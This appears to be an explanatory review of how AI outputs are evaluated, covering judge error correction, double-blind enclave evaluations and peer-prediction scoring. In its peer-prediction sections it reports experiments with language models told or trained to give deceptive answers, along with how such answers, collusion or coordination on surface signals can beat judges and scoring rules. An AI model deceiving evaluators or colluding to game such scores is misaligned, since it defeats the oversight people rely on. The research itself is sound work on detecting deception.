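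Calibrating a judge only on other authors' work would make the absolute score less accurate. Using the specificity of 80% for both authors would give A an estimated rate of 64%, 14 points above its true rate.

### What the correction costs

The corrected rate is uncertain because both the observed rate and the error rates are estimates. Suppose the judge grades n answers, and people have labelled m₁ good answers and m₀ bad ones. Writing p for the observed rate, t for the corrected one, s₁ for sensitivity and s₀ for specificity, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

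[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + t² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)²

The 95% confidence interval is t plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Lee and colleagues also adjust it slightly for small samples. A weaker judge makes the denominator smaller, which widens the interval. The denominator is 0.25 for A's work and 0.49 for B's, so the same uncertainty in the numerator adds about twice as much to the variance for A.

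If the judge grades 1,000 answers from each author, and people label 100 good and 100 bad answers from each, A's corrected rate is 50% ± 13 points and B's is 55% ± 8. The difference is 5 ± 15 points, which is far too uncertain to tell which author is better. Narrowing the margin to ± 5 would take labels for about 700 good and 700 bad answers per author, or roughly 2,800 in all, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers. Without an AI judge, people could reach the same precision by grading about 765 randomly chosen answers from each author, or about 1,530 in total.

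For these two authors, then, the judge adds work instead of saving it. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise than using the same labels for direct human grading. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the easier AlpacaEval comparisons, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

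The correction worked well in trials. In simulations with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate. The researchers then used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena. They set aside a random 10% of each model's human-labelled comparisons to estimate the judge's errors and repeated this 100 times. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the corrected intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

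With some judges, the correction also brought the ranking closer to the human one, which a single set of error rates could not have done. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is narrow enough to show that a judge's raw scores are misleading but too wide to separate models of similar quality.

To make better use of a limited number of labels, Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten good answers and about ten bad ones to see which kind the judge gets wrong more often, then labelling more of the kind that contributes most to the uncertainty. The method treats human labels as the truth, so its results reflect any mistakes or tastes that the labellers share.

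### Google's audit method

In October 2026 Google published guidance on checking AI judges. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes three recommendations. The first is to score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary, since large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric. The second is to compare the judge with human experts using measures that correct for chance agreement. The third is to use several judges, either by giving each criterion to a separate evaluator or by running at least two different models on the same output and watching for disagreement.

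The guidance overlaps with the protocol that Norman and colleagues proposed. As Lagonsin describes it, the guidance has the same gap, because it includes a warning about self-preference but no direct measure of it. In the example above, Judge A could give the same verdicts every time and agree well with experts overall, yet still put the wrong author first. A second judge would reveal the problem only if it did not share A's preferences. Calculating the judge's error rates separately for each author would fill the gap. This needs no data beyond the human comparison that Google already recommends, as long as the labelled set includes enough bad answers from each author.

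### Double-blind evaluation

All these methods assume that the model's maker has not seen the test. But an outside evaluator who tests a commercial model through its maker's servers has to send the maker the questions, which may end up in later training data. The alternative is for the maker to hand over the model itself, which companies almost never do.

In August 2026 Google and several partners announced a method for avoiding this problem. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In one, AVERI, a non-profit think tank working on third-party audits of AI developers (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*), used unreleased questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate. In the other, the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

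Both tests ran in a *secure enclave*, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the owner of the computer cannot read it. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and each side checks that this is the software it agreed to.
2. Each side uploads its material in encrypted form, the model from Google and the questions from the evaluator.
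3. Each side reviews the other's code. It may hide parts of its own code, but the hidden parts can call only approved functions that cannot send data out.
4. The code runs once both sides have approved it, and the results go to the evaluator.

The arrangement hid the questions from Google and the model's inner workings from AVERI, but AVERI knew that it was testing Gemini, and Google knew who was testing it. The name can therefore be misleading, because in a double-blind drug trial neither the patients nor the researchers know who received the drug. The arrangement also did not include the kind of blinding that bears on self-preference, which is hiding the author from the grader.

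The claim to be first also depends on its qualifiers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call the pilot the first double-blind evaluation of "a proprietary, frontier class AI model". A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used the same approach, but on GPT-2, which was old and public, and five rows of a public dataset. OpenMined argues in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial did not count as the milestone because neither side had anything confidential to protect. That argument is fair, although "frontier class" is a generous description of Flash-Lite, which Google introduced in 2025 as the cheapest model in its family.

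The protection was also incomplete. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite with approved functions, so AVERI agreed to run code it could not fully inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint, so AVERI had to trust Google for part of the proof that Google could not see the questions. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the expense went to legal agreements and code review.

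The pilot did not test the grading, which is the larger limitation for comparing models. AVERI alone graded the answers from its test, gave Google a confidential report and published no score, so outsiders cannot check its standard or compare Gemini with another model. Running the grading program inside an enclave could help with this too. Every developer could then use the signed fingerprint to check that the organisers had used the same judge, prompt and rubric for all of them, without seeing the questions. Checking that the judge was equally accurate for all of them would still require human labels for each author's work.

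## Scoring agents and evaluators when there is no answer key

Human labels are expensive, and for some work nobody can supply reliable ones. *Peer prediction* is designed to work without them. It scores each agent by how much its report helps predict what other agents report. Under the right conditions, an agent gets its best expected score by reporting honestly.

### Why paying for agreement fails

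*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced the method for product reviews, grant proposals and other cases where there may be no outcome to check. Simply rewarding raters for agreeing with one another can encourage them to lie. In the paper's example, half of all products are good and half are bad. A good product pleases 85% of its buyers and a bad one 45%. A buyer who dislikes a product can calculate that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of liking it. If she is rewarded for agreeing with the next buyer, she should claim that she liked it.

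Peer prediction uses one buyer's report on a product to calculate a probability for the next buyer's report, then scores that probability with a proper scoring rule. If a buyer who disliked the product says so, the system predicts a 54% chance that the next buyer is pleased, and her expected log penalty is 0.69. If she pretends to have liked it, the system predicts 71%, and her expected penalty rises to 0.75. Honesty is therefore her best choice, as long as the next buyer is honest too.

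The system needs the 85% and 45% in advance. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, also from 2004, avoids this by having people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Answers that are more common than people predicted score well. Suppose 60% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and 40% say Harrisburg, but on average people expected only 25% to say Harrisburg. Harrisburg is the surprisingly common answer, and it is correct. According to MIT News, a later voting rule based on this idea made 21.3% fewer errors than simple majority votes. It can overrule a mistaken majority, but only if enough people know both the right answer and how common the mistake is.

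### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted the method to AI systems in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several agents answer the same question, and another language model, the *expert*, estimates how predictable their answers are. The score of answer s is

sum over the other answers t of [log Pr(t given s) − log Pr(t)]

To get the first term, the researchers show the expert three earlier questions with both agents' answers, then the new question with answer s. They record the probability that the expert gives to the exact text of answer t. For the second term, they repeat this without any of the first agent's answers. The difference is how much s helped. The expert never gives an opinion on which answer is better. (The algorithm in the paper's main text also has each answer predict itself, which would reward strange answers for being hard to guess.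 The version in the appendix leaves this out, as do the proofs.)

The expert also receives a score, log Pr(t given s) + log Pr(t), which is the logarithmic score for its two predictions. Organisers could use this to compare experts without an answer key, although it measures how well an expert predicts other agents, not how well it recognises the truth. Qiu and colleagues did not need this score in their experiments.

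Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is "yes" half the time. Agents A and B are honest and each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Agent C flips a coin. A and B then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. An expert that has learned this and sees A's answer assigns B's answer a probability of 82% if it matches A's and 18% if it doesn't. Without A's answer, it would assign 50%.

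| Agent | Score when A and B agree (82% of questions) | Score when they disagree (18%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | ln(0.82/0.5) = 0.49 | ln(0.18/0.5) = −1.02 | 0.22 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C scores zero because a coin flip doesn't help predict anyone's answers. A and B score higher, but they also score 0.49 on the 1% of questions they both get wrong.

### How well it separated honest from deceptive answers

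Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects from existing tests and rewrote them to need free-form answers. They used the known answers only to check their results. In one set of experiments, they instructed some copies of a model to give false but convincing answers while other copies answered honestly. They then measured how well the scores predicted which copies were honest.

Ordinary AI judging, in which a model rates each answer from 1 to 10, did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the models writing the answers were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it tended to improve as the size gap widened. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can predict most of an answer by itself, so the other agent's answer adds little. A weak expert depends on that answer, so a misleading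 one harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

Their more detailed results are less clear-cut. This table shows how often the honest copy outscored the deceptive one for three of the six experts, where chance would give 50%.

| Expert | Authors: SmolLM-360M | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 54% | 71% | 66% | 80% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 50% | 62% | 54% | 44% |
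| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 75% | 81% | 75% | 74% |

The smallest expert roughly followed the predicted pattern. The 3-billion-parameter expert did not, and it favoured the deceptive copy when paired with the largest authors. The 7-billion-parameter expert did well even with authors smaller than itself.

Another test compared the scores with whether each answer was correct. The numbers are correlations, so higher is better.

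| Size of expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Ordinary AI judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction beat ordinary judging with small models but did worse with large ones, and the largest judge gave the best result overall. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction scored wrong answers higher than right ones on average. Qiu and colleagues reply that a continuous score always correlates weakly with a yes-or-no label. That explains little here, since a normally distributed score that perfectly separated the better half of the answers from the worse half would have a correlation of 0.80 with the label.

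Averaging the results by subject gives a stronger overall correlation of 0.50. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, so the method worked best in a field where answer keys are relatively easy to obtain.

The researchers first lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than the same training with scores from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge.

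### Asking whether two answers share a source

Qiu's method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to pieces of text, which some commercial providers don't supply. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) instead had a model judge whether two responses come from the same source, which any chatbot can do. If two summaries both preserve the facts of an article, a model can tell that they share a source. This is harder if one summary is vague or full of invented details.

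The model that answers the question, the *critic*, sees real pairs, in which two agents worked on the same document, and shuffled pairs, in which they worked on different ones. The measure, *total variation distance mutual information* (TVD-MI), is

TVD-MI = share of real pairs identified as real + share of shuffled pairs identified as shuffled − 1

A critic that recognises 80% of real pairs and 90% of shuffled ones gives a score of 0.7, and one that guesses gives 0. This is the formula for Youden's J, used in an earlier section to measure the quality of judges, but here it measures how much information two agents' answers share.

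One advantage of TVD-MI is that it cannot exceed 1. Robertson and Koyejo prove that, unless we know something about how the agents write, a sample can guarantee only a limited amount of ordinary mutual information, the quantity that Qiu's scores estimate. With 100 pairs, the limit is about 13 units (using natural logarithms) at roughly 95% confidence, however much information the texts share. For TVD-MI, the corresponding limit is almost exactly its maximum of 1.

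They tested the measure, TVD-MI, on two translation tasks, seven summarisation tasks and one task of reviewing scientific papers. GPT-4o-mini played about 30 agents per task, some faithful and others lazy or deliberately misleading, and also served as critic and judge. In the nine translation and summarisation tasks, a pair of faithful answers had a 70% to 77% chance of scoring higher on TVD-MI than a pair with one problematic answer. For an ordinary judge that could see the source, the range was 65% to 74%, even though each of its scores combined many comparisons. In the reviewing task, the chance was only 54% with TVD-MI and 48% with the judge.

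Robertson and Koyejo then disguised the answers to one summarisation task by changing the case of every fifth letter, adding formatting tags, padding the text or inserting repeated patterns. TVD-MI fell from 77% to between 71% and 76%, while the judge that saw the source went from 66% to between 54% and 67%. The changes were fixed, however, and no agent adapted its answers to exploit the critic.

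Manipulated content gave more mixed results. The table shows average scores for some of the agents and for texts that people wrote.

| Task and kind of text | TVD-MI | Judge that saw the source | Judge that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: human summary | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| News: faithful AI summary | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| News: conspiracy theory | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| News: altered facts | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
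| Papers: human review | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Papers: faithful AI review | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Papers: misrepresented method | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Papers: altered results | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Papers: low effort | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Both judges preferred a conspiracy theory to a human summary of the news. TVD-MI scored the human summary higher, but only by about 0.01. For scientific papers, it scored low-effort reviews and reviews with altered results higher than real human reviews and almost as high as faithful AI reviews. One likely reason is that a single model wrote all the AI texts, so they had more in common with one another than with anything a person wrote.

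### What the guarantee assumes

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under peer prediction, meaning that no agent can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected score. This is because an agent can only report its private answer or some distortion of it, and distorting an answer cannot make it more informative about other agents' answers.

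The proof assumes that all agents and experts have the same beliefs about how the answers are related, that each agent has one private answer to each question, and that agents don't coordinate. Another theorem allows their beliefs to differ, but only if there are many agents and experts with beliefs drawn from the same population. According to its formula, even the simple yes-or-no example above needs about 640 agents and 640 experts to keep the possible gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% probability. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the training experiment had four agents and one expert.

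The score can also encourage honesty only in a model that responds to it as an incentive. Most of the models in these tests had never trained on the score, so their results are evidence that it can detect deception, but not that it makes models honest.

The assumption of a single private answer is especially easy to violate. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that every student grading an essay can also see its length. Suppose A and B ignore the content of the questions in the example and answer "yes" whenever the wording is longer than average. They always agree, and each earns ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 per question, about three times the 0.22 they earned by honest work. Gao and colleagues prove that when agents can see such an easy-to-observe shared signal, no general scoring method based only on their reports can guarantee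 that honesty scores highest.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which online workers soon learned to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid more than truthful ones. Gao and colleagues note that reports in other experiments were mostly truthful.

### Agents that share a mistake

AI agents can agree on a falsehood without coordinating or lying. Suppose A and B learned from the same data and always give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. C learned independently and is right 90% of the time. A and B predict each other perfectly and score an average of 0.71 per question. C matches each of them only 58% of the time and averages 0.03, so the most accurate agent scores lowest. The honesty guarantee still holds, because all three report what they believe.

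Models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so shared mistakes may become more of a problem as agents improve.

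Mixing model families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have an error rate of 20%, both will be wrong on 9.8% of claims when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and on 8.2% when it is 0.26. The researchers measured these average correlations within and across model families, respectively, using one method of reading the models' internal activations. The observed rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another method it rose slightly. When the researchers used the models' written verdicts instead,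 up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

Consensus can still be useful. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among different models was the best available way to choose among 12 candidate answers on every benchmark that was not already nearly solved. But in *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues found no consistent gain from polling models on questions whose answers are hard to verify, even at 25 times the cost of a single answer. The results may differ because a hard maths problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that fail independently rarely agree on one, while a popular misconception leads them all to the same wrong answer.

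### The authors' replies

To check whether their method simply rewards resemblance to the majority, Qiu and colleagues repeated the deception test with models from three different families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive agents. Weaker experts again did better. They also tested a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people, and got similar results.

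Their results were less favourable with larger groups of deceivers. With four Llama agents and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half the agents were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher at that point, but results were inconsistent across subjects when three of the four agents were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as an open problem. These tests don't address the objection about honest mistakes, because in all of them the false answers came from agents that were instructed or trained to deceive.

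Robertson and Koyejo largely concede the point. They write that their measure captures information shared with peers, "not correctness", and recommend using it alongside judgement from the relevant field instead of ranking agents by it alone. They add that an agent could raise its score by including more details from the source, whether or not they are useful.

### Adding a few trusted checks

Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share. If every evaluator overrates an answer by two points, the differences between their scores are the same as they would be without the error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that finding such an error requires an outside reference or an extra assumption.

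Logic can supply the assumption needed to score models without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", so that exactly one statement in each pair is true. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, and an evaluator can detect it without knowing which statement is false. The check gives a guaranteed minimum for shared errors, but it misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

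The outside reference can be a small number of checks by trusted graders. Gao and colleagues propose checking a random share of reports, rewarding agents for agreeing with the trusted grader on those reports, and giving a fixed reward for the rest. Suppose careful grading takes effort equivalent to 1 point and raises an agent's chance of matching the trusted grader from 50% to 80%. If a match earns 20 points, careful grading raises the expected reward for a checked report by 6 points, so it is worth the effort when more than one report in six is checked. An agent's reward doesn't depend on what other agents report, so agents gain nothing by coordinating.

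Gao and colleagues prove that this simple scheme gives a stronger guarantee than a large class of peer-prediction methods and needs fewer trusted checks. Even Qiu and colleagues advise testing several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers before choosing one. Their results varied so much between experts that this small answer key seems essential.
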